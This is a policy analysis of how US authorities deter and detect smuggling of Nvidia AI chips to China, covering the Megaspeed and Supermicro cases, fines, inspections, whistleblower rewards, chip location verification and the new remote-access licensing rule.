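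House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the case. In August 2025 Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce investigators after they had declined to meet him, and the Justice Department later asked agents to pause their work, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), which relies partly on the New York Times. Commerce says its agents followed procedure. The request to pause could also be a normal step when prosecutors take over a case. Keeping the investigation secret is a less convincing reason, since Megaspeed had known about it since the June visit.

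The late listing limits what Megaspeed can buy in future, but the chips it already has stay where they are. The listing also affects the company's financial backers. BIS listed six other companies linked to Megaspeed, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In 2024, Apex lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as security. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the decision.

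That loan makes it less clear that a data-centre company has more to lose than a shell company. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024, far more than any broker. But a lender with a claim on the whole business would normally collect before a government trying to enforce a fine. The size of Apex's claim is not public, but if it is large, the owners may have little of their own money at stake.

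### What Nvidia gains and what it risks

Nvidia keeps a much larger share of the price of a server than the company that assembles it. If Nvidia earned a 70% margin on $2 billion of sales to Megaspeed, its gross profit was $1.4 billion. On the simple formula, a fine of twice the sales would deter a supplier with that margin from knowingly breaking the law only if the chance of punishment were above 35%.

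Nvidia's actual incentive to divert chips is probably smaller. When Nvidia can sell every chip it can make, diversion adds almost no profit, because an honest customer would have bought any chip that goes to a false one. The incentive grows when supply catches up with demand, or if Nvidia values having Chinese programmers use its products. This reasoning applies less well to a salesperson, who earns credit for a particular customer's order but not for a rival's.

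Nvidia's legal risk looks low so far. Asianet Newsable's *Supermicro, Nvidia Reportedly Face DOJ Scrutiny In Separate Inquiries* cites a report that there was no indication prosecutors would seek criminal charges against Nvidia. The company's political risk is greater, because it needs US licences to sell in China and the goodwill of the officials who decide what it may sell there. Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a real effort to prevent leakage.

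The Megaspeed affair also led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign on 12 November 2026, amid scrutiny of his personal relationship with Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed by then. The board reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia's shares fell almost 13% in the week of the resignation, a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors were also reacting to the loss of a founder, so the fall can't all be attributed to concern about lax customer checks. Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee export compliance, without a fine or charge prompting it to do so.

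### Refusing to sell and refusing to repair

Nvidia made its "no sell" decision 17 months before the government's listing. A private company can act this quickly because it needs no hearing, agreement between agencies or proof of a crime. The decision came only a month after investigators asked for Nvidia's records. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the official statement gives no reason for the decision, but the timing suggests that the government's interest prompted it. If so, an inquiry with no penalty attached was enough to make Nvidia drop a customer worth billions of dollars.

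How much the ban achieved is disputed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told RedState that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, and asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. An Entity List entry binds chip designers, server makers and distributors at once. A designer's own refusal to sell stops direct sales, but it stops indirect ones only if server makers and distributors know about it and apply it to related companies.

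A private ban can also be unfair. A customer may lose its supply without an official notice or a formal way to appeal, and a data-centre company that depends on one chip designer could go out of business because of a mistaken suspicion.

Nvidia has also said that it provides service and support only for authorised products. This policy affects diverted chips wherever they are, even if nobody has identified the smuggler. Suppose a Chinese buyer would pay $1 million for a server with full support but only $750,000 for one that nobody will repair. A broker who buys the server for $550,000 would then make $200,000 instead of $450,000. If the fine is twice the purchase price, the chance of being fined at which the broker breaks even drops from 41% to 18%.

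Buyers can recover some of that value by purchasing spare machines or paying independent repairers. Chinese buyers paid up to $1 million for B300 servers in spring 2026, which suggests that many of them will accept a machine without Nvidia's support. Refusing service can also deprive Nvidia of information. A repair request would give it a serial number and perhaps a location, but owners who expect a refusal have no reason to make one.

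### Charging employees but not the company

If prosecutors charge only employees, a company may decide it is better off not inspecting its customers closely. Suppose a suspicious customer brings in $120 million of gross profit a year and a thorough inspection would cost $2 million. If the inspection finds that the customer is diverting chips, the company is $122 million worse off. If nobody inspects and the authorities later discover the diversion, the employees go to prison and the company keeps the money. Taking the profit from every diverted sale, whether or not the company knew about the diversion, would remove the reward for not inspecting, and adding a fine would give the company a reason to inspect.

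Prosecutors can charge a company for what its staff did, as they charged Supermicro in 2006. On 24 November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, in a trial with no individual defendants (The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026)). The jury convicted even though Huawei's lawyers blamed isolated acts by a few of its more than 200,000 employees, a defence similar to Supermicro's. Huawei plans to appeal.

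People often reply that investors punish the company anyway. Supermicro's shares fell from $30.73 to $20.53 on the day after prosecutors announced the charges, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* and CFO Dive. Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026) puts the loss in market value at more than $6 billion, which is about 25 times the estimated gross profit from the pass-through company. If shareholders expected a loss of that size to last, a 4% chance of it would outweigh the profit. Shareholders have also sued the company, alleging that it hid how much it depended on illegal sales to China.

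The shares recovered to above $50 by June because demand for AI servers was so strong, according to Goldbach's *Super Micro Aktie Absturz!*. They later fell again, dropping more than 12% on 12 November alone after reports of a new inquiry into whether firms linked to Alice Huang had helped smuggle Supermicro servers. Supermicro says Megaspeed was never its customer. The shares closed at $23.76 on 27 November, according to *Super Micro Aktie* (2026), which also cites thin margins and weak cash flow as causes of the decline. Oracle reportedly cancelled an order worth more than $1 billion, but it is unclear whether the investigations were the reason.

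Investors also react to the discovery of a diversion, whoever discovers it. A company that found a false customer and reported it might see its shares fall almost as far as one that waited for the FBI to find it. In that case, market losses would encourage companies to prevent diversion but discourage them from looking for past diversion. If the charges are true, the prospect of a market loss did not stop Liaw, although losing a third of his $464 million stake would have cost him about $150 million.

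The other private punishment is losing suppliers, which Supermicro seems to have avoided. Al Bayan's *خديعة الـ 2.5 مليار دولار* reports that the company's finance chief told analysts in May that its share of chip supplies had not changed. Supermicro accounts for roughly 9% of Nvidia's revenue, according to DigiTimes, so cutting it off would have hurt Nvidia badly and punished thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong. Dropping Megaspeed would hurt Nvidia much less. Chip designers are therefore likely to cut off customers they can replace, and much less likely to cut off their largest partners.

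Supermicro could still be penalised. A grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission have both demanded documents from it. BIS has until 2030 to bring a civil case over the sales of spring 2025, and it doesn't have to prove that the company acted wilfully. The maximum fine on the $510 million of servers sold in those weeks alone would be about $1 billion. Cadence and Applied Materials were each penalised more than three years after their last known violations.

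If BIS brings a case, its treatment of the August 2025 audit will matter to every other server maker. A large penalty reduction for trying to inspect the customer would make inspections worth paying for, even when clever employees defeat them. But if BIS gave full credit for an audit that a few people staged, companies could learn to buy the cheapest inspection that qualifies for the reduction.

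## Larger fines or surer detection

In the simple formula for a supplier's expected loss, doubling the fine raises the loss as much as doubling the chance of punishment. Research on offenders suggests that the chance of getting caught usually matters more than the size of the penalty. But most of that research is about street crime, while Congress is deciding how to deter server makers, distributors and data-centre companies, many of them outside the United States.

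### What deters offenders

In two reviews published in 2013, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found more consistent evidence that people respond to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Lengthening already long prison sentences seemed to prevent few additional crimes. Most of the evidence on certainty concerned the chance of arrest, often where visible police patrols deterred people from committing crimes. Nagin found much less evidence that a higher chance of conviction after an arrest has the same effect.

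The economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary reached a similar conclusion in 2017. They found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better legal jobs, but far less evidence that harsher sentences reduce it.

Making punishment more certain doesn't always work either. A programme in Hawaii gave people on probation frequent drug tests and a few days in jail for each failure. In a randomised trial, participants were less than half as likely as other probationers to be arrested for a new crime. Researchers then repeated the trial in four other states and reported in 2016 that the programme had not reduced arrests overall.

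Studies of companies find that fines have a larger effect. In a 2005 study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mainly because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Warnings without a fine had no detectable effect. However, the mills, unlike chip distributors, already expected the regulator to learn of most violations, because they have to measure their own discharges and report them.

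An experiment on Danish taxpayers, published by Henrik Kleven and colleagues in 2011, shows how much the expectation of being caught matters. People hid almost none of the income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax office, but a good deal of the income that only they themselves reported. Letters threatening an audit made people declare more, and letters saying an audit was certain had a larger effect than letters giving a 50% chance of one.

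Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed the research on corporate crime in 2014. They found that most measures had weak or inconsistent effects when regulators used them alone, and that crime fell more clearly where regulators combined several.

### From burglars to server makers

The argument that harsher penalties deter little is weaker for large companies than for burglars. Few burglars know the sentence for burglary in their county, but export lawyers circulate the details of every BIS settlement within days. Fines also have more room to rise than prison sentences. GlobalFoundries paid 3% of the value of its illegal sales, so a larger fine could still change a similar company's decision. Raising the prison sentence a broker faces from 20 years to 25 is unlikely to change the broker's decision.

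The case for surer detection is weaker across borders. Police who catch a burglar can arrest him immediately, but a BIS officer who finds empty racks in a Malaysian data centre still has to find the servers and whoever sold them, and may need another government's help. Nagin's evidence therefore supports spending on detection most clearly where discovery leads quickly to an arrest, a seizure or the loss of a supplier.

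### More inspectors

BIS has 25 enforcement officials overseas and has asked Congress to fund 65. In total, Kessler requested another $179 million a year for enforcement to add 370 positions. That is about $484,000 per position, which also has to cover expenses such as travel and equipment. He told Congress that his officials already have more cases and leads than they can handle.

BIS enforcement brought in about $3.20 for every dollar it cost in fiscal 2025, but that average depends heavily on the Cadence penalty. An additional inspector might spend a year checking compliant data centres and bring in no money, but the checks could still deter diversion.

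In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten ways of checking where chips are, who owns them and what they are used for. They consider only methods that could be working within about a year. On-site inspection is among the few they rate as highly effective. The company first sends its licence, floor plan and list of serial numbers. Inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the list, photograph them and file a report.

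Checking a small sample of servers can be enough to detect diversion. If a company has secretly removed 10% of its servers, an inspector who checks 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one missing. But the inspector needs a reliable list of what should be there. BIS has records of what each customer has bought over time, but its general rules don't require buyers to keep an inventory. Only data centres in a special pre-approved category have to keep one and report on it twice a year.

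Inspections can also fail because companies prepare for them. US prosecutors allege that defendants in the Supermicro case deceived inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who shows inspectors around and confirming that the machines work. Serial numbers can be forged, so a stronger test is to verify a running chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it.

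In the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on facilities that Iraq had declared and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, an inspector who counts every chip in a declared data centre will learn nothing about chips in an undeclared warehouse.

### Cheaper ways to look

Video inspections avoid the cost of travel. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee with a camera to show a particular rack or a code written on paper. Avellar and Grunewald rate both versions as only moderately effective, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video.

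Avellar and Grunewald rate a more unusual method as highly effective. BIS would pick chips at random from a register and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to meet the deadline. They suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, because the embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

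They expect little disruption because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. In one American fleet of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 2,000 chips replaces nine a year, so a request for 20 would more than triple the usual number of removals. A site with 20,000 chips replaces about 90 a year, so the same request would be a minor nuisance. The method therefore suits large data centres better than small ones, unless BIS accepts a smaller sample and a lower chance of finding anything.

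Private auditors could do much of this work if BIS accredited them, which would spare the government from hiring hundreds of inspectors. No accreditation system exists yet, and one would have to address a conflict of interest, since an auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason not to find missing chips.

### Better use of trade data

Before a controlled shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight company files the details electronically. Avellar and Grunewald find that BIS has the authority to compare that filing with the licence, the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's records, but that it is unclear how systematically it does so. They suggest a platform that would use language models to do much of the reading.

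They nevertheless rate the effectiveness of document checks as low, because smugglers can forge paperwork. Chips also become harder to trace after the first sale, because a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply many small resellers around the world whose records BIS can't easily obtain. Document checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

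Company records can reveal a false customer before the sale. Software can search corporate filings for links between a buyer and a firm on the Entity List, or find that a company ordering thousands of AI chips has never run a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald rate the ownership search as moderately effective and the line-of-business check as less effective. Neither check can show what the buyer does after the sale.

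Automated checks can also flag too many shipments. Suppose 100 of 10,000 shipments are being diverted to China, and a program flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 80 diverted shipments and 495 legitimate ones, so only about one warning in seven would be right. An agency with more warnings than it can handle would need people to sort them, or a second source of evidence to narrow them down.

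### Paying people who already know

Employees can tell investigators things that documents don't show, such as who is really behind an order. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of original information they provide. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to open a website for reports within 120 days, start investigating credible ones within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. The bill would also prohibit employers from dismissing or harassing anyone for reporting a violation.

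The bill copies a programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission has run since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. By mid-2025 the programme had awarded informants more than $2.2 billion. Since each award is 10% to 30% of the penalty, Grunewald calculates that informants had contributed to $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. In one case, three Merrill Lynch employees who exposed the misuse of customers' money shared $83 million, a fifth of the $415 million settlement.

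These totals overstate the programme's effect, because the Commission would have discovered some of the violations without help. The programme's effect on behaviour matters more for deterrence. Grunewald reports that the few existing studies suggest the programme has reduced accounting fraud and insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance programmes.

The case of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, shows how an informant could help. TSMC made parts for Huawei's AI chips and reported this to the US government only after an outside research firm took apart a Huawei chip and traced it to TSMC's factories. By then TSMC had shipped millions of the parts. Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. Grunewald estimates that an insider who had spoken up halfway through could have earned more than $150 million.

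The size of the fine affects whether an employee reports a violation. Suppose an engineer knows about an illegal $10 million sale and expects to lose $1 million in future earnings by reporting it. The next table assumes that the engineer's reward is 20% of what BIS collects.

| Fine | Reward | Chance of payment needed to make reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (half the sale's value) | $1 million | 100% |
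| $20 million (the current maximum) | $4 million | 25% |
| $40 million (the proposed maximum) | $8 million | 12.5% |
| $200,000 (all that a shell company owns) | $40,000 | Never worthwhile |

A higher maximum fine can therefore improve detection at companies that can pay it. This counters the extra concealment that a heavier fine encourages, particularly in schemes that need several people. If five employees know about a diversion and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

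The bill ties informants' rewards to fines, so they would have little to gain from reporting shell companies, or foreign resellers from which BIS can't collect. A reward financed another way, such as from seized chips, could help.

Grunewald discusses several other weaknesses. Employees might exaggerate, or bypass their company's compliance staff to protect a reward. The securities programme requires informants to swear that they are telling the truth, bans people who file frivolous reports and rewards those who raise the problem internally first. Long delays in payment can also discourage people from risking their careers; the Merrill Lynch informants received their money two years after the settlement.

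The money available to informants would vary greatly from year to year. Since 1996, BIS cases have produced a median of $13 million a year in penalties, adjusted for inflation. If every case had come from an informant, informants would have shared at most $3.9 million in a typical year. In 2025, when penalties totaled $324 million, they could have shared $97 million. Grunewald thinks current penalties are enough to get the fund running within a year or two.

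Some informants can already earn a reward. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists a Justice Department pilot programme for corporate whistleblowers and lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which cover tariff evasion and fraud in government contracts. A warehouse worker in Penang is unlikely to know about either, so anyone running a programme aimed at chip smuggling would also have to advertise it.

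### Chips that report their location

A server at a known location can help to show where an AI chip is by timing the chip's reply to a challenge. The chip signs the reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China.

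A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. No reply could mean that the chip is in China, in storage or broken. Regulators would therefore have to decide how long a chip may go without replying before someone investigates.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper estimate for the first year is less than the American price of 30 B300 servers, and a small fraction of what BIS wants for more staff. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. If smugglers divert chips before anyone plugs them in, the system can't detect them, although their replies would later be missing.

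Owners may try to make a distant chip look close. The verifier has to allow for ordinary network delays, and someone relaying messages can use that allowance to hide extra distance. *5G CATS* estimates how much distance could be hidden when the check runs over a mobile network. In simulations of ordinary 5G, honest replies varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide almost 4,000 kilometres. A specialised low-latency service cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. A check that precise would easily distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in southern China, but not a chip in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border.

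The low-latency design needs a radio inside the chip package and a private 5G station at every approved data centre, so it can't help with chips Nvidia has already sold. So far, its inventors have simulated only one chip per station and left out some of the safeguards.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for US government audits. But it runs on the customer's own machines, and *5G CATS* points out that the operator of such software can disable or remove it. Nvidia's requirement will deter diversion only if a customer that stops reporting risks losing its supply of chips.

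In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, Nvidia staff had told him they could track the chips, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* reports a different objection from executives, who fear that foreign customers will avoid American chips that send data to the US government.

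Even perfect tracking of chips would miss remote access, because the chips never move. To detect remote access, auditors would have to examine how much computing power a cloud provider supplies to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate this new method as moderately effective.

### What Congress is considering

The proposal furthest along is the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders approved adding it to the annual defence bill. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one still needs a final vote.

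The table also draws on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), wtfvote.us's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026).

| Proposal | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| Location or inventory checks for exported AI chips (Chip Security Act) | Cleared for the final defence bill, December 2026 |
| Rewards for informants (Stop Stealing Our Chips Act) | Passed the Senate on 20 May 2026, then held at the House desk |
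| A similar House bill on informants | Approved in committee by 43 votes to 1, April 2026 |
| Maximum fine of $1.2 million or four times the sale's value | Approved in House committee, April 2026; Senate version in committee since 24 June |
| Ten years instead of five to bring a case | Approved in House committee by 44 votes to none, April 2026 |
| More BIS officers abroad | Approved in House committee by 41 votes to 3, April 2026 |
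| Modern computer systems for BIS | Approved in House committee by 39 votes to 5, April 2026 |

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The Chip Security Act may require less than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version approved in committee in March let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" inspections, and gave it up to a year to impose one. Inspections on a predictable schedule give a company time to prepare. Under an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), officials would also be asked to consider looser export rules for chips that carry these mechanisms, which could give honest buyers a reason to accept tracking.

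The increase in fines proposed in the U.S. Senate's *ECRA Penalty Increase Act* would apply only to future violations, so it could not raise the penalty for any sales that Supermicro or Megaspeed has already made.

### How the tools depend on each other

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using cheap checks to decide where to use expensive ones. Location messages could run continuously, a video inspection could follow if chips stop responding, and officials would travel only if the video left doubts. An informant could also direct officials to a warehouse that is not on any list.

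Location records could also make fines easier to impose. A chip designer can now say that it did not know where a distributor's customers sent its chips. That defence becomes much weaker if the designer's own software shows that 500 chips have disappeared from a data centre in Johor. A designer that fears liability may therefore prefer software that collects as little data as possible, unless the rules specify what it must record.

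Better detection adds little deterrence if the violations it uncovers go unpunished. If inspectors discovered 50% of diversions instead of 25%, but prosecutors and BIS still had the staff to punish only 10 cases a year, suppliers would face the same number of penalties as before. Some of the new money for detection would therefore have to pay for lawyers and investigators.

### Measuring the return on each dollar

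Raising the maximum fine is cheaper than doubling BIS's enforcement staff, which would cost well over $100 million a year and might not double the number of diversions BIS discovers. But a higher maximum does not deter shell companies, and large companies often settle for much less than the maximum. The two measures should therefore be compared by how many chips each keeps from being diverted, separately for large and small companies.

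BIS could compare larger fines with surer detection by dividing foreign data centres at random into three groups. It would write to the first about the higher fines, promise the second a much greater chance of a surprise inspection, and send the third nothing. A year later, it would inspect a random sample from each group and count the missing chips. To see which measure achieved more per dollar, it would work out how many fewer chips were missing in each of the first two groups than in the third, and divide that reduction by the measure's cost, including legal disputes.

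The comparison would require many inspections. If 5% of data centres divert chips and a measure halves that share, BIS would need to inspect about 900 sites in each of the three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 2,700 inspections, compared with the 1,840 end-use checks of all kinds that it made worldwide in fiscal 2025. If most exported chips reported their location, BIS could make the same comparison mostly from those reports and inspect only the sites where chips had stopped reporting.

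## Whether other governments help to enforce the penalties

BIS can inspect data centres abroad only if the local government allows it, and it also needs that government's help to seize the remaining chips or arrest whoever sold the missing ones. Without such help, the US can penalise a foreign supplier only through its dollars, its American supplies or its travel.

### Four ways to reach a supplier abroad

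US prosecutors can seize dollars that foreign banks hold in the United States, as they did with $6.9 million linked to the missile-parts trader Karl Lee. A trader in Shenzhen who sells servers for yuan has no such money to lose, although someone earlier in the supply chain probably paid for the servers in dollars.

A supplier that needs more American goods can lose access to them, and that loss halted ZTE's operations within four weeks. US rules that cover a foreign-made chip still apply after a factory builds it into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). But a ban on future supplies does little harm to a broker who already has the servers and wants no more.

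Suppliers who travel can be arrested abroad, as Sihai Cheng was in London. Countries usually extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, so a broker is easier to extradite for fraud than for breaking an American export rule that the other country does not share.

The supplier's own government has the most direct power. Its police can search a warehouse, freeze a bank account and seize servers the same day. But they enforce the laws of their country, which may be earning a lot from the trade.

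### Taiwan's forgery charges

In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a senior Nvidia manager and eight other people over an alleged scheme to send B300 servers to China, the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers went to China through Japan and Indonesia. The Next Web's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* puts the price in China at about double the US price. At $550,000 a server, the markup on 74 servers would be about $40 million.

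Prosecutors are seeking a five-year sentence for the manager for forgery and breach of trust, not illegal exporting. According to a prosecutors' document cited in ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*, Nvidia's sales of high-end AI servers require a strict review, and company staff must visit any customer that buys more than eight. An employee who knowingly approves a false customer deceives the employer, which can be a crime whether or not Taiwan bans the export.

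In a related case, prosecutors also charged three people with aggravated breach of trust under Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act. Wang and Wu report in Focus Taiwan that one of them allegedly issued four false invoices, which helped move about NT$39 million (more than $1 million) out of the electronics company Albatron.

Charges of breach of trust and forgery apply more readily to employees than to independent brokers. The owner of a small trading company has no employer to betray, and may not need to forge anything if the next buyer asks no questions. The charges also put little pressure on large companies, because the employer is the victim in a breach of trust. Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia or Supermicro.

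Taiwan's planned offence of illicitly exporting AI servers to China would let prosecutors charge a seller who had deceived nobody.

Taiwanese investigators can also seize the goods. In May 2026 they seized 50 AI servers and NT$9 million in a case of alleged smuggling to Hong Kong, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* (2026). If each server was worth $500,000, the owners could lose $25 million, even if they were shell companies with no money in the bank.

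### Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand

Singapore also prosecutes false statements rather than the export itself. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up with their servers. Its wider investigation concerns possible false declarations in server purchases, including some from Supermicro.

*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help despite repeated requests, especially over Supermicro. Singaporean police can find out what a buyer declared, but proof that the declaration was false may be in Supermicro's records in California or in US intelligence files. American prosecutors may not want to share evidence before Supermicro's co-founder goes on trial in March 2027. Twenty years earlier,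 German prosecutors had similar trouble getting evidence about A. Q. Khan's suppliers from American and British intelligence agencies.

The two countries worked together more closely on Megaspeed, which their officials visited in June 2025. Singapore has since barred Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, from returning. She is now thought to be in China, where either country would find it much harder to question her.

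In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips, and told companies to give 30 days' notice. Smugglers will not apply for permits, so customs officers still have to find their shipments. That would be easier if the officers knew how many chips each data centre should have. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A company that had imported 5,000 chips but used only enough electricity for 1,000 would then attract attention.

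Malaysia also has a lot to lose from a reputation for smuggling, and perhaps from finding too much of it. The country has approved about $95 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. The conflict of interest may be sharper in Thailand. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that US officials suspect a key company behind Thailand's national AI effort of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of Supermicro servers to China. If they are right, Thai police would have to investigate a company that their own government relies on.

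### Caught between two governments

Reselling a restricted American chip is not a crime in China, although a trader who lies to Chinese customs about a shipment may be committing one. Under blocking rules issued in 2021, China's commerce ministry can also order companies not to comply with a particular foreign measure, including an American one. A company that complies anyway risks a fine, and Chinese businesses that lose money as a result can sue it. Companies can apply to the ministry for an exemption.

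In 2026, Beijing issued an instruction to ignore some US sanctions. The instruction concerned independent oil refineries, not chips, but it could make distributors less willing to name their customers. The trade lawyer Fisher-Owens told Kharon that some distributors would still name them because they cared more about pleasing their American or European suppliers.

A distributor's choice depends on which government it has more reason to fear. Suppose an American supplier's business is worth $2 million to a Chinese distributor, and there is a 40% chance that the supplier will leave if the distributor won't name its customers. Refusing would then cost the distributor $800,000 on average. If naming them carries a 5% chance of a $10 million lawsuit, doing so would cost $500,000 on average, so the distributor would name them. If Beijing extended its instruction to chip controls and the chance of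 a lawsuit rose to 15%, naming them would cost $1.5 million on average, and the distributor would refuse.

The American supplier would then have to give up the sale or sell without knowing who the buyer was. Larger US fines would make the supplier more likely to give up the sale, but would not help it identify the buyer.

### Shipping chips or renting them out

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that chips rented in other countries could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

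Since 19 November, a US rule has required suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit. Twenty-eight B300 servers, which cost about $15 million in the United States, would therefore exceed it.

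The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre later starts renting that much power to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some Chinese AI companies had tried to reserve capacity abroad before the rule arrived. The 90-day deadline means that an earlier contract does not exempt the data centre.

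Chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. Grunewald and Fist saw the benefit of not asking as a weakness of the earlier rules, and this presumption removes much of that benefit.

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Garekar expects the exemption to give Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local operators in Singapore. American companies still cannot serve Chinese customers freely, because the separate limit on data centres applies to them too, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

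The following table uses illustrative figures to show how the rule could change the decision of a data-centre company in Malaysia with $100 million of servers. Before the rule, the company faces no penalty for renting the servers to Chinese customers and a 20% chance of a $200 million fine for shipping them to China. After the rule, it faces a 30% chance of the same fine for renting to Chinese customers without a licence.

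| Choice | Average gain before the rule | Average gain after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rent to Chinese customers | $20 million | A loss of $40 million |
| Rent to other customers | $12 million | $12 million |
| Ship the servers to China for a $50 million profit | $10 million | $10 million |
| Ship them for a $70 million profit, if renting less makes chips scarcer in China | Not applicable | $30 million |

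The company starts by renting to Chinese customers. If prices in China stay the same, the rule leads it to rent to other customers instead. If prices there rise enough, it ships the servers to China, the diversion that the older rules were meant to prevent. The new licence requirement for Malaysia could offset this by making officials more likely to notice missing servers. If the chance of a fine rose to 30%, the average gain from shipping would fall from $30 million to $10 million, and renting to other customers would again be the best choice.

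Illegal renting is probably easier to punish than smuggling, because the machines stay where inspectors can find them, the customer pays every month, and the operator usually wants more chips. A smuggler may have closed the company before anyone notices that the servers are gone.

However, the rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations, and that BIS supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill. The fine will deter a data-centre company less if the company expects a court to strike down the rule.

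BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence for chips sent to a data centre whose main user was Chinese, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. This will surprise many operators. In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) repeated that companies with Chinese parents needed licences for chips wherever they were, but it did not tell bona fide data centres to stop their existing work. Punishing operators for sales they thought were lawful would do little to deter future violations and could make companies trust official guidance less.

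### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

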